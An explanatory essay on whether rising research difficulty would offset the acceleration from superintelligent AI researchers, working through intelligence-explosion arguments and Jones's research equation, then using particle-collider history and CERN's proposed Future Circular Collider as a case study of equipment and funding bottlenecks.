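# Could diminishing returns to research cancel the speed-up from superintelligent AI?

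## The argument that rising difficulty cancels rising intelligence

A field of research has diminishing returns when each advance takes more work than the last. This pattern is common, and the usual explanation is that earlier researchers made the easy discoveries. Progress has still continued, largely because the number of researchers has kept growing.

A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, would expand the research workforce on an unprecedented scale, because its owners could run many copies at once, at high speed and without rest. Some writers expect this to compress centuries of discovery into years. Others expect rising difficulty to offset the extra effort and leave science moving at roughly its old pace. Part of the disagreement is about particular sciences, since a shortage of ideas limits some and a shortage of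 telescopes or patients limits others. The rest is about fairly simple mathematics and is easier to settle.

*Research effort* is the amount of research work done in a year, counted in researchers or their equivalent in AI work. *Research productivity* is progress per unit of research effort. For computer chips, it could be measured as the yearly percentage gain in density divided by the number of researchers. Under diminishing returns, research productivity falls as a field advances.

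### The intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good named the optimistic idea an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though many writers date it to 1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good had already used the word "explosion" in a 1959 IBM lecture, quoted on Stafforini's website, where he tied it to research in general: people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to the machines.

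Chalmers (2010) turned this into an explicit argument in *The Singularity*. He argued that people will build AI as intelligent as themselves, then AI more intelligent than any person will follow, and then AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The reasoning about machines that design machines supports the last step, because if every machine can and does design a successor more intelligent than itself, the sequence never ends.

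But an endless chain of redesigns may add only a little intelligence in total. Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 10% more intelligent, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on its predecessor, but none gets more than about 22% above the starting point. The argument also needs assumptions about how large the steps are and how long they take.

Chalmers adds a second idea, which he calls the speed explosion and credits to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI systems take over the work of designing the processors. After the first doubling, the designers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This works only if every doubling takes two years of thinking from the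 designers' point of view. If research has diminishing returns, later doublings take more thinking than earlier ones.

### A finite pool of discoveries

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish caught live in the shallows and bite at anything. Those that remain are warier and deeper, so the wait between catches grows from minutes to weeks. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher built an account of science around rising cost decades earlier, but the clearest application of the idea to self-improving AI is a blog post by François Chollet, the AI researcher who wrote the Keras software library for deep learning.

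Chollet (2012) argues in *The Singularity is not coming* that scientific progress is linear because every major discovery multiplies the effort that the next one takes, so exponential growth in difficulty offsets exponential growth in resources. He notes that the number of scientists doubled about every fifty years between 1500 and 1900 and then rose about tenfold in fifty years during the twentieth century, and that computers became a million times faster after 1960. Yet physics, in his judgement, advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940.

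To show where the difficulty comes from, he simulated a new field with 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery has an impact and a required effort, both random numbers between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another. Each has 100 points of effort to use over a career and picks the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total impact within that limit. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher contributed 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

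The whole pool holds about 5,000 points of impact and would take about 5,000 points of effort to empty. The first researcher gets 16% of the impact with 2% of the effort by making the discoveries that are both easy and important. Chollet calls the decline exponential, but the three averages don't quite fit that description. In an exponential decline, each total would fall by the same factor, whereas the second researcher's total is 39% of the first's and the third's is 79% of the second's. Chollet acknowledges that he had no data on how impact and effort are really distributed.

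A bigger limitation is that discoveries in the simulation never make later ones easier, as the microscope and the computer did in real research. The simulation explains fairly well why a fixed pool of discoveries yields diminishing returns, which few people on either side dispute, but it leaves out the feedback that the intelligence explosion depends on.

### Why the self-improving AI stagnates

Chollet restores the feedback by considering an AI that does research on AI and rewrites itself as it learns. After its first discovery, it works at a speed proportional to everything it has learned so far. He takes the simulation to have shown that each discovery is less valuable than the one before by a constant factor, so the total the AI can learn is finite. Once it has learned nearly all of that, its speed hardly changes. Each further discovery then takes about the same time but adds less and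 less knowledge, and the rate of progress falls towards zero.

The algebra is sound, but the result follows directly from the assumptions that speed is proportional to total knowledge and that total knowledge can't exceed C. Together, these put a ceiling on speed. For instance, if each discovery adds 80% as much knowledge as the last, the AI's total knowledge can never exceed five times what the first discovery added. Intelligence doesn't change the limit, because even an AI that worked infinitely fast would stop at C.

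Chollet's argument arrives at a ceiling because he treats two descriptions of difficulty as equivalent: that equally important discoveries take ever more effort, and that equal amounts of effort yield ever less important discoveries. In the long run they have very different consequences. If each discovery takes twice the effort of the last, a thousandfold increase in total effort still yields about ten more, and enough effort could produce any number of them. If instead each unit of effort yields a fixed fraction of what the previous unit did, the gains add up to a finite sum that no amount of effort can exceed. Chollet's claim that progress stays linear as resources grow exponentially requires the first kind of difficulty, but his claim that AI would stagnate requires the second.

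There may be a real ceiling. Chalmers accepts that physics limits both speed and intelligence, but thinks human brains are probably nowhere near those limits. Chollet allows that if enough big discoveries remain, progress could look exponential for a while before it fades. The height of the ceiling therefore matters a great deal, and the model contains no information about it.

A fairer test removes the ceiling and lets both effects compound. If each discovery multiplies the speed of research by *a* and the work needed for the next discovery by *b*, each step takes *b*/*a* times as long as the last. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 2, each step takes 4/3 as long as the one before, so progress slows down. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.5, each step takes 3/4 as long, and since 1 + 3/4 + 9/16 and so on adds up to 4, all the steps together take only four times as long as the first. Discoveries get harder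 in both cases, so that fact alone isn't enough to determine which factor is larger.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a more concrete version of the same calculation. It starts with a single AGI, an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people, which writes one research paper a month on a fixed stock of computers. Two papers halve the computing power an AGI needs, so after two months the same computers can run two AGIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and growth keeps slowing. If the next doubling takes only three papers, it arrives in a month and a half, and if each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the whole infinite series of doublings fits within eight months. The pace stays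 constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

Series like this tend to produce infinities that nobody believes in, but a finite number of steps can still be informative. In a worked example, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a first step of 4.5 months and makes each later step 0.76 times as long as the one before. Nine steps take about 17 months, by which time the growth rate has risen more than tenfold.

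Self-improvement can save a lot of time even when difficulty grows faster than intelligence. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 2, each step takes longer than the last, and the first ten together take about 50 times as long as the first. If the work still doubled at each step but the speed never changed, they would take 1,023 times as long. Self-improvement therefore removes about 95% of the wait.

The pessimistic conclusion would hold if each discovery raised research speed by a fixed amount but multiplied the work needed for the next discovery. Progress would then eventually slow, whatever the exact numbers. This may be true of some fields, but the 2012 essay offers no evidence that it is true of AI.

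### New paradigms

In real fields, the pool of possible discoveries can grow, because one discovery can make others possible. The transistor opened up research into its uses, and quantum physics did something similar on a larger scale. Chollet saw that this could undermine his model and replied by applying the model to paradigm shifts. He argued that the pool of possible shifts is finite and that researchers find the most fruitful ones first. Exponentially growing resources therefore produce more and more shifts, but each matters less, so the stock of available discoveries grows only linearly.

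This moves the assumption to paradigms without adding support for it. He assumes that the pool of paradigms is finite and, again, that early discoveries don't make later ones easier. But writing and the computer were paradigm shifts that each plausibly helped with every later one.

Another reply is that returns have diminished because human researchers have been working through what minds like theirs can discover. Gwern, in *Scientific stagnation*, grants that diminishing returns are among the most plausible reasons to doubt a technological singularity, but points out that a healthy genius today is clever in much the same way as one 1,500 years ago. Software that can modify itself might start on a new curve, which would also flatten, though perhaps far above anything people have achieved. The argument is suggestive, but it's hard to know how much weight to give it. Better minds would remove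 difficulty that comes from the limits of human minds, but they may not remove difficulty that comes from the world, as when the next particle is heavier or the next galaxy fainter.

### The research equation

Economists have a more general tool for the whole question. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected to theories in which more research means faster growth for ever, because the record of the industrialised countries did not fit them. The equation that came out of his alternative is now standard:

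dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, or another measure of achievement that suits the field, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort, and δ is a constant that makes the units consistent. The pace of progress depends on research effort and on how far the field has already come.

The exponent λ is the *duplication parameter*. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because people working at the same time repeat one another's work. The exponent β is the *difficulty parameter*. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, δ R^λ / A^β. If λ is 1, each time A doubles, effort must rise by a factor of 2^β to keep the same percentage growth, which is twofold if β is 1 and fourfold if β is 2. If β is 0, percentage gains never get harder.

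β also has a less obvious turning point at 1. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, notes that below 1 past discoveries still make researchers more productive in absolute terms, even though each percentage gain costs more. Above 1, even equal absolute steps get harder. His survey of estimates runs from about 0.2 for computer chips to 6 or 7 for maize and soybeans.

This equation sets no upper limit on A. If effort stays constant, A keeps rising forever, but more and more slowly. Other outcomes depend on how effort changes over time.

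If effort jumps once and then stays flat, growth also jumps but then fades, because a higher A makes each further percentage gain harder. If effort grows at a steady rate *n*, growth settles at a steady rate of λ*n*/β. With λ at 1 and β at 2, growth of 2% a year requires effort to rise by 4% a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also uses 4%, rounded from an estimate that research effort grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015.

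The difference between steady percentage growth and Chollet's linear progress is mostly one of scale. If a quantity grows by 2% a year, its logarithm grows linearly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose improvement is roughly linear when measured in Elo points, the usual rating, and exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nobody has a natural unit for measuring progress in physics, so the claim that physics advances linearly is not by itself evidence for or against the economists' equation.

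The third possibility is that effort grows because A does, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. Suppose A is the efficiency of AI software, and AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Ord substitutes this into the equation and finds that the exponent on A changes from 1−β to 1+λ−β. Growth accelerates when that exponent is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. Each gain in software then adds more to the research workforce than to the difficulty of the next gain.

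This contest is usually summarized by a single number, the *returns to research effort*, or *r*, which is how many times the AI research workforce doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, slows if it is below 1, and continues at a constant percentage rate if it is exactly 1. In the simple case just described, *r* equals λ/β. In the step-by-step model, it equals log *a* / log *b*, which gives about 0.6 for the slowing case and 1.7 for the accelerating one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes *r* as a rate of return. When it is above 1, each round of progress adds more research capacity than the next round needs. Published estimates of *r* for AI software fall on both sides of 1.

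AI software can still improve a lot when *r* is below 1. Forethought works through a case where *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling of AI software takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. This counts as a fizzle, but the software improves about thirtyfold in a bit less than a year.

### A hundredfold rise in effort

To see how much diminishing returns reduce the speed-up, suppose that λ is 1, that β is 2, which is fairly steep, and that technology initially grows by 2% a year. Research effort then rises 100-fold overnight and stays at that level.

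In the first year, A more than doubles. After ten years, it is 6.4 times its starting level and growing by about 5% a year. After about 25 years, it reaches ten times its starting level, and growth is back to its original rate of 2%. By then, 100 times as many researchers produce the same percentage growth as the original workforce did, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 100. Someone who compared only the growth rates in year 0 and year 25 would miss the tenfold increase in A that the superintelligent workforce produced.

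On the old path, with effort rising by 4% a year, the same tenfold gain would have taken about 115 years, which is also how long effort would have taken to rise a hundredfold. The jump therefore amounts to bringing forward the next century's workforce, and it produces the next century's technology in 25 years. Diminishing returns eventually end the speed-up, but the technology still arrives about 90 years earlier.

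The effect of the jump depends on what it is compared with. If effort had stayed flat, the tenfold gain would have taken nearly 2,500 years, and the jump makes it exactly a hundred times quicker. If effort keeps growing at 4% a year after the jump, technology reaches ten times its starting level after about 17 years and then stays close to ten times the level of the old path permanently. If the new workforce instead stays the same size while the old path's workforce keeps growing, the old path catches up after about 162 years.

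The choice of β affects the length of the burst more than its intensity. At β = 1, the burst lasts about 50 years and raises A a hundredfold before growth returns to 2%. At β = 3, it lasts 16 or 17 years and raises A less than fivefold. In every case, the burst takes a little over a fifth of the time the old path would have needed for the same progress. Duplication weakens the burst more. If β is 2 and λ is 0.5 instead of 1, the hundredfold workforce counts as only tenfold, and A rises about threefold before growth returns to 2%.

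The example has no feedback, because the extra effort comes from outside and never grows. Suppose instead that the workforce starts at a hundred times its old size and then grows in proportion to A, as AI researchers on a fixed stock of computers would. With β at 2, *r* is only 0.5, well below the level needed for an explosion. Progress is then exactly linear, as Chollet expected, but A still reaches ten times its starting level in four and a half years. Growth doesn't fall back to 2% until A has risen a hundredfold, which takes about 50 years, compared with 230 at the old growth rate.

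### What "cancel" could mean

Much of the dispute depends on what "cancels" means. Someone who says that rising difficulty cancels rising intelligence may mean that progress never runs away, that it speeds up only for a time, or that it does not speed up at all. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The argument is strongest against runaway acceleration, because progress would have to keep accelerating over many rounds, with *r* staying above 1 as the easy gains disappear. Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may come near human intelligence, but doubts that very fast growth would last long enough to carry it orders of magnitude further. He gives the example of human population, which grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century. A 1960 model extrapolated this trend to an infinite population in 2026, but growth slowed.

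The time that self-improvement takes also limits growth, even where *r* is above 1. Ord argues that each cycle of self-improvement takes some minimum time, such as months to design a better way of training a model or decades to replace the machines that print computer chips. Unless those times shrink quickly towards zero, growth may be faster than exponential for a while but can't rise towards infinity by a fixed date. Ord thinks it likely that the times have a lower limit. He also warns against taking comfort from this, since research at a constant ten times the human pace would still deliver a decade of progress every year.

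The standard equation predicts that any single increase in effort will speed up growth only temporarily, and there is at least one large historical example. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1950. According to Jones, only about 0.3 percentage points of that came from population growth, the one source that can continue indefinitely in his model. The rest came from more schooling, more women in paid work, a larger share of people in research and less waste of talent. These changes must all end at some point, so seventy years of ordinary growth consisted mostly of temporary speed-ups. How long a speed-up takes to fade depends heavily on β. In his calculations, growth that starts at 2% and is falling to 1% gets halfway there in 14 years if β is 3, and in about 200 years if β is 0.2.

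This is also why people who agree that ideas get harder to find can draw opposite conclusions from it. In *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, Karnofsky expects stagnation by default, because the share of people who could become researchers is limited and the population may eventually reach a limit too. For the same reason, he thinks advanced AI could cause an explosion in innovation, since it would add researchers when the supply of human ones runs short. The harder discoveries become, the more a field depends on growth in effort, and the more difference a new source of effort makes.

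The equation doesn't support the claim that there would be no speed-up at all. As long as λ is above zero, more effort means faster progress from the first day, however large β is. A hundredfold rise in effort could achieve nothing only if it were the wrong kind of effort. The equation treats effort as a single number, R, but a real research programme consists of thinking, building, waiting for results and paying for it all. A superintelligence would multiply the thinking. If a field is short of something else, that shortage is a bottleneck, which limits overall progress however fast the other steps become. Chollet rests his case on this point in a later interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*. He says that self-improvement is real, but that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. This is a better argument than the one from 2012, because it doesn't depend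 on a finite stock of discoveries. Its strength depends on the field, and on whether a very intelligent researcher could find a way around the bottleneck.

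## Particle accelerators

Particle accelerators speed up charged particles, such as protons or electrons, and smash them together so physicists can study what comes out. Few sciences depend so clearly on the size of their equipment, so this is a natural field in which to look for a bottleneck. The largest machine today fills a circular tunnel 27 km long. Its proposed successor would fill a 91 km tunnel and would not collect data before the mid-2040s.

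### From a laboratory bench to a 27 km ring

Nuclear physics began with very little equipment. In 1909 Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden, who worked under Ernest Rutherford in Manchester, fired alpha particles from a radioactive source at a thin gold foil and counted the flashes on a small screen. A few particles bounced almost straight back, and Rutherford concluded in 1911 that nearly all the mass of an atom sits in a tiny nucleus. The apparatus stood on a bench, and the radioactive source itself gave each particle its energy, a few million electronvolts (MeV). An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. A thousand MeV make a GeV, and a thousand GeV make a TeV.

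To get more intense beams and higher energies, physicists had to build machines. Ernest Lawrence's cyclotron, at Berkeley, used a magnet to bend particles into circles and gave them an electric push twice per turn, so they spiralled outwards as they sped up. His first working model, in 1931, was about 11 cm across and reached 80,000 electronvolts. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018) compares another early Lawrence cyclotron, 32 cm across, with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The cyclotron accelerated protons to 1.22 million electronvolts, while the LHC, which is 9 km across, accelerated them to 6.5 trillion. The energy increased by a factor of about five million and the diameter by a factor of about 28,000.

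The teams grew as well. Lawrence and his student M. Stanley Livingston reported their 1.22 MeV protons in a paper with two authors. A 2015 paper presenting a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass from the two largest LHC experiments had 5,154 authors.

Most of the heavier particles in the Standard Model, the accepted theory of fundamental particles and forces, came from a short list of colliders:

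| Collider | Ring | Collision energy at the discovery | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEAR, Stanford | 0.23 km | 3–5 GeV | charm quark (1974), tau lepton (1975) |
| PETRA, Hamburg | 2.3 km | about 30 GeV | gluon (1979) |
| Super Proton–Antiproton Synchrotron, CERN | 6.9 km | 540 GeV | W and Z bosons (1983) |
| Tevatron, near Chicago | 6.3 km | 1.8 TeV | top quark (1995) |
| LHC, CERN | 27 km | 7–8 TeV | Higgs boson (2012) |

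The bottom quark is missing because physicists near Chicago found it in 1977 by firing protons at a fixed target. The energies of the last three machines somewhat overstate their reach, because protons are made of quarks and gluons, and a collision between two of these particles involves only a fraction of the protons' energy.

Costs rose much less steeply than energies. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* puts the construction cost per GeV of collision energy at about 60 million Swiss francs for CERN's Proton Synchrotron, which started up in 1959, and 0.3 million for the LHC, both in 2008 francs. At collision energies of about 7.5 GeV and 14,000 GeV, that implies total costs of roughly 450 million and 4.2 billion francs. The cost of a leading machine therefore rose about ninefold while its energy rose nearly 1,900-fold, so each tenfold increase in energy about doubled the cost.

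That comparison understates the LHC's cost, because CERN built it in a tunnel already dug for an earlier machine. *Considerations On Energy Frontier Colliders After LHC* (2017) puts the cost at about $10 billion, presumably because it counts more of what the project used. Even at that figure, engineers became far better at reaching high particle energies cheaply, the opposite of what we would expect if research productivity were simply falling. The problem is how much energy the next discovery needs.

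### Why smaller distances take more energy

Every particle behaves as a wave, and its wavelength shrinks as its momentum rises. A beam can't reveal detail much finer than its wavelength. The smallest visible distance in femtometres is roughly 0.2 divided by the energy in GeV. A proton is a little under two femtometres across, so a collision at 1 GeV can reveal features about a tenth of its size, and one at 1 TeV can reveal features a thousand times smaller again. Halving the distance always takes twice the energy. To produce a heavy particle, a collision must also supply the energy equivalent of the particle's mass, which is 125 GeV for a Higgs boson.

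High energy then requires a large ring or strong magnets, since a fast particle is harder to bend. For a proton near the speed of light, the relation is

E ≈ 0.3 × B × R

where E is the energy in GeV, B the magnetic field in teslas and R the radius of the bend in metres. The LHC's magnets reach 8.3 teslas, so holding protons at 7,000 GeV takes a bending radius of about 2,800 metres. Lawrence's magnet already produced more than one tesla. In eighty years, therefore, magnets improved less than tenfold, and the size of the ring had to supply most of the rest.

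Electrons radiate energy whenever a magnet bends their path, and the loss per turn rises with the fourth power of their energy. This is why the proposed 91 km ring would reach electron collision energies of only 365 GeV, far below what the LHC reaches with protons in a much smaller ring.

### How the growth in energy slowed

In the 1950s Livingston plotted the energy of accelerators against the year they started, using a logarithmic scale for energy, and got a nearly straight line. Palmer and Gallardo, in *High Energy Colliders*, extended the plot to six decades and measured growth of about 33-fold per decade. They measured energy as the beam energy that would produce the same collision with a stationary target. Most of the energy of such a beam goes into moving the debris forward, and the energy available to the collision grows only as the square root of the beam energy, so their rate is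 equivalent to a little under sixfold growth in collision energy per decade. Shiltsev (2014), in *High-energy Particle Colliders*, measured collision energy directly and found tenfold growth per decade until the early 1990s. The two rates differ, but both describe exponential growth over a long period.

The exponential trend lasted so long because physicists kept changing the method as each one levelled off. Cyclotrons stopped working well once protons moved fast enough for relativity to upset their timing, so physicists turned to synchrotrons, which raise the magnetic field as the particles speed up. They later improved the focusing, adopted superconducting magnets, and collided beams with each other instead of firing them at stationary targets.

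Growth slowed sharply after the early 1990s. The Tevatron collided particles at 1.8 TeV in the late 1980s and the LHC reached 13.6 TeV in 2022, about a 7.5-fold rise in 35 years. Tenfold growth per decade would have produced about a 3,000-fold rise. Palmer and Gallardo had expected the LHC by 2005, which would have kept it almost exactly on their trend line, but it started in 2008 and first ran near its design energy in 2015. *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators* (Shiltsev, 2014), which estimates the price of future machines from the costs of 17 large ones, concludes that colliding beams still have some potential but that progress has slowed considerably.

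Money explains a good deal of this. *Modern and Future Colliders* (2020) lists large proton machines that governments abandoned after work had begun, including ISABELLE in New York and the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, which the US Congress cancelled in 1993. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, describes the Texas machine as an 83 km ring with about three times the LHC's energy. It would have kept the field much closer to the old trend. Europe did build the LHC, but CERN had to cut roughly 800 permanent staff during construction to absorb the cost. Congress did not cancel the Texas collider for lack of ideas, so a cleverer design team would probably not have saved it.

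### Rescher's exploration model

In *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher (1996) offers a general explanation of why mature sciences become so expensive. He compares research to exploration, with ranges of temperature, pressure and energy in place of territory. People start near everyday conditions, where their senses are enough. Once they have found what is there, they must move further out, which takes equipment. This comes in levels, each roughly ten times more capable than the last. Each level allows a limited number of major findings before it reaches what Rescher calls "discovery saturation", after which further major findings require the next level.

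Rescher doesn't think science will end. In his view, nature isn't arranged around human surroundings, so remote conditions hold as many new phenomena as familiar ones and are only more expensive to reach. He also writes that progress depends on better equipment and "not on human ingenuity alone", which is directly relevant to what a superintelligence could do.

His formula for this picture, as summarized in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, is that knowledge grows only as the logarithm of the available information, so exponential growth in information yields linear growth in knowledge. He applied the same rule to scientific effort. If one step forward takes ten units of work in total, the next takes a hundred and the one after that a thousand. This is the standard research equation with progress measured on a logarithmic scale. Therefore, even if Rescher's law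 holds exactly, a large jump in effort would still bring a long, though temporary, speed-up.

Some accelerator physicists take a similar view of their field. *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* argues that the logarithm of a collider's energy is the right measure of what it can discover, so decades of exponential growth in energy produced only a steady, linear advance. This assumes that each tenfold increase in energy reveals about as much as the one before. The masses of the known particles allow a rough check. There are three heavy fundamental particles between 1 and 10 GeV (charm, tau and bottom), two between 10 and 100 GeV (W and Z), and two between 100 GeV and 1 TeV (Higgs and top). None have been found so far above 1 TeV, although the LHC has explored only part of that range.

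Seven particles are too few to establish a law, but up to 2012 they fit Rescher's logarithmic rule fairly well. Since then the LHC has produced many measurements but no new fundamental particle. If the next tenfold step also yields none, returns will have fallen below what the rule predicts, and Rescher's assumption that phenomena are spread evenly will have failed. It's also possible that the Standard Model was a finite set that physicists have now completed, in which case the lack of new particles would be weaker evidence that discoveries are getting harder.

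Saturation is also less tidy in practice than in the model. In 1974, a Brookhaven accelerator that had been running since 1960 produced one of the two independent discoveries of the charm quark. The discovery that neutrinos have mass, one of the biggest surprises of recent decades, came without an accelerator, from underground tanks that detected neutrinos from the atmosphere and the Sun. The tanks were large and costly, so Rescher could still count them as a new level of equipment, but they were not a step toward higher energies.

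His remarks about physical limits are also misleading here. He gives the speed of light as an example of a barrier that becomes exponentially harder to approach. But discovery depends on the protons' energy, which could still rise a thousandfold even though protons in the LHC already travel only about three metres per second slower than light. Magnets, land and budgets limit collision energy, which is still far from any physical limit.

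### The survey of Nobel-winning discoveries

Counting particles ignores how important each one was. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen tried to measure importance by surveying scientists about discoveries that had won Nobel prizes. Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018) excerpts their Atlantic article about the survey. Each scientist saw two discoveries from their own field and picked the more important one. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* gives the example of choosing between giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007, and the Compton effect, which won in 1927. According to UnHerd, the survey included 93 physicists from the world's top departments. Collison and Nielsen then calculated, for each decade, how often a discovery from that decade would be picked over one from another decade.

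Physics had its best years from the 1910s to the 1930s, when researchers worked out quantum mechanics, and has broadly declined since. *Science is getting harder* notes that in chemistry and medicine, the second half of the twentieth century was better than the first, with no clear trend within the second half. Since the number of scientists grew enormously over the period, even flat quality would suggest diminishing returns to research. But the survey measured only importance and did not measure effort.

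The results stop at the end of the 1980s because only three physics discoveries made since 1990 had won a Nobel Prize by 2018. Collison and Nielsen treat that scarcity as a further sign of decline, but it could equally reflect longer waits for prizes. Physics Today's *The Nobel Prize delay* finds that prizes awarded more than 20 years after the discovery are becoming more common in every field, and fastest in physics. Clancy reports that about 90% of awards before the 1970s went to work from the previous 20 years, compared with around half by 2015. The 2013 physics prize, for example, went to the theorists who had proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, so a count by year of discovery could easily credit the LHC's greatest success to the 1960s.

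Age also helps a discovery look important, because later work has had more time to build on it. Every physicist learns quantum mechanics as a foundation, while a result from 1985 has had less time to become one. The foundations of any subject come first, whether or not the later work was harder. The survey is decent evidence that physicists admire early twentieth-century discoveries more than late twentieth-century ones, but it is much weaker evidence about particle accelerators, since it covers all of physics and ends two decades before the LHC started.

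### The Future Circular Collider

CERN's planned next machine is the Future Circular Collider, a 91 km ring under the French-Swiss border. Its first stage, the FCC-ee, would collide electrons with positrons, their antiparticles. These collisions are much cleaner than proton collisions, so the machine would measure the Higgs boson and related particles very precisely, but it would not set an energy record. A proton collider of about 100 TeV, the FCC-hh, could later replace it in the same tunnel.

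By the end of October 2026, nobody had approved either stage. On 22 May the CERN Council adopted a strategy that names the FCC-ee as the preferred next project, and CERN (2026) aims for a decision by 2028, once its management has worked out how to pay for it. Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) gives a price of 15.3 billion Swiss francs, or about $19 billion, with construction from the early 2030s and data from around 2045. Slightly more than a third of the money, over 5 billion francs, would go on digging the tunnel. The whole LHC cost less than that, based on the francs-per-GeV figures above.

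According to Swissinfo's *Le pari à 15 milliards du CERN dans un monde incertain*, half the money for the LHC's successor should come from member states' contributions. CERN hopes for another 3 billion euros from the European Union, private donors have pledged 860 million, and about 4 billion francs are still missing. Germany, the largest contributor, supports the project in principle but objects to using the EU budget. Local groups object to the electricity use and to the 8 million cubic metres of excavated rock. In October, CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, was still lobbying European governments. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) puts the start of operation in the late 2040s.

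If the money falls short, CERN could build a reduced version with two detectors instead of four, less power and no study of the top quark. This would save only about 15%, because the tunnel costs the same. China has its own design for a similar collider but left it out of its 2026–30 plan, and its physicists have offered to join the European project instead. Riordan (2026) argues in *The Future Circular Collider is unduly risky* that a fragmenting world order makes such a large international project questionable and that CERN needs a proper "Plan B".

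The proton stage is much further off. It would reach about seven times the LHC's energy in a ring 3.4 times as long, so by the formula above its magnets would need about twice the field. *Πράσινο φως του CERN για τον διάδοχο του Μεγάλου Επιταχυντή Αδρονίων* (in.gr, 2026), a Greek news report on the May decision, says that nobody can yet accelerate protons to such energies and that CERN is assuming the technology will exist in time. The electron stage should run for 15 years first, so the proton machine is unlikely to start before the 2060s. A sevenfold increase in energy over some forty years would roughly match the slow growth since the Tevatron.

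### What more thinking could shorten

Superintelligent researchers could take over the reasoning and computing, which are a substantial part of this work. They could calculate the Standard Model's predictions more precisely, which could reveal small deviations in existing data. They could also design better magnets and search for better superconductors. About 1,500 experts worked on the feasibility study for the Future Circular Collider, and an AI workforce might do the equivalent in weeks.

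Choosing which collisions to keep may be the most valuable near-term task for AI. The LHC's beams cross about 40 million times a second, but the detectors can store only a few thousand of these crossings. Automatic filters discard the rest within moments, using rules based on what physicists expect to be interesting. A better filter could catch something the current ones discard, without anyone having to build a new tunnel.

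AI had begun to contribute to this field by late 2026, but it had not changed any project's schedule. *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) reports that CERN and the French company Mistral AI signed a statement of intent in October for a "Large Physics Model", which they would train on billions of simulated collisions. The model should replace some of the specialised programs that identify the particles produced in a collision. The partners gave no budget or date.

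Better analysis can't recover events that never happened. Over 15 years the FCC-ee should produce about 2.7 million Higgs bosons, according to CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026). If only one Higgs boson in 100 million decays in a particular way, that sample will probably contain no example for any AI to find. For common decays, random error shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so halving it takes four times as many. Even an AI that extracted twice as much information from each collision would reduce this error by only 29%, but the LHC's current upgrade should cut it by two-thirds by producing about ten times as many collisions as the original machine. The upgrade keeps the LHC shut until 2030, and the upgraded machine will then run until 2041.

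Under the FCC-ee schedule, digging would start in about 2033, operation would begin in about 2046, and the full set of data would be complete in about 2061. If superintelligence eliminated all the planning before 2033 and made the analysis instantaneous, 13 years of construction and 15 of data collection would remain, or 28 of the 35 years to 2061. Faster thinking alone would therefore make the project only about 1.25 times faster. Part of that saving is unrealistic, because the years before 2033 will be taken up largely by persuading governments.

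Colliders could be built faster, however. CERN timed the new collider to follow the upgraded LHC and to fit what its members can afford each year. More tunnelling machines, shafts and magnet factories would shorten construction, and 15 billion francs would be much easier to fund in an economy that AI had made several times richer. It's hard to say how much faster construction would go, because that depends on robots, factories and public budgets. Building a collider in five years seems possible with enough money and machinery, but doing it in five months would need a construction industry unlike any that exists.

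### A new idea instead of a larger machine

Many critics doubt that a larger collider will lead to the next discovery. According to in.gr, they complain that CERN is betting on hypothetical particles for which there is no sign, and they fear that such a large commitment could trap the whole field. If physics has stalled because it lacks the right theory, a superintelligence might help more than any collider. Canelli points out that the Standard Model explains neither dark matter nor why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. These problems have been open for decades. A better theory might solve them using existing data, or point to a cheap experiment that nobody has thought of.

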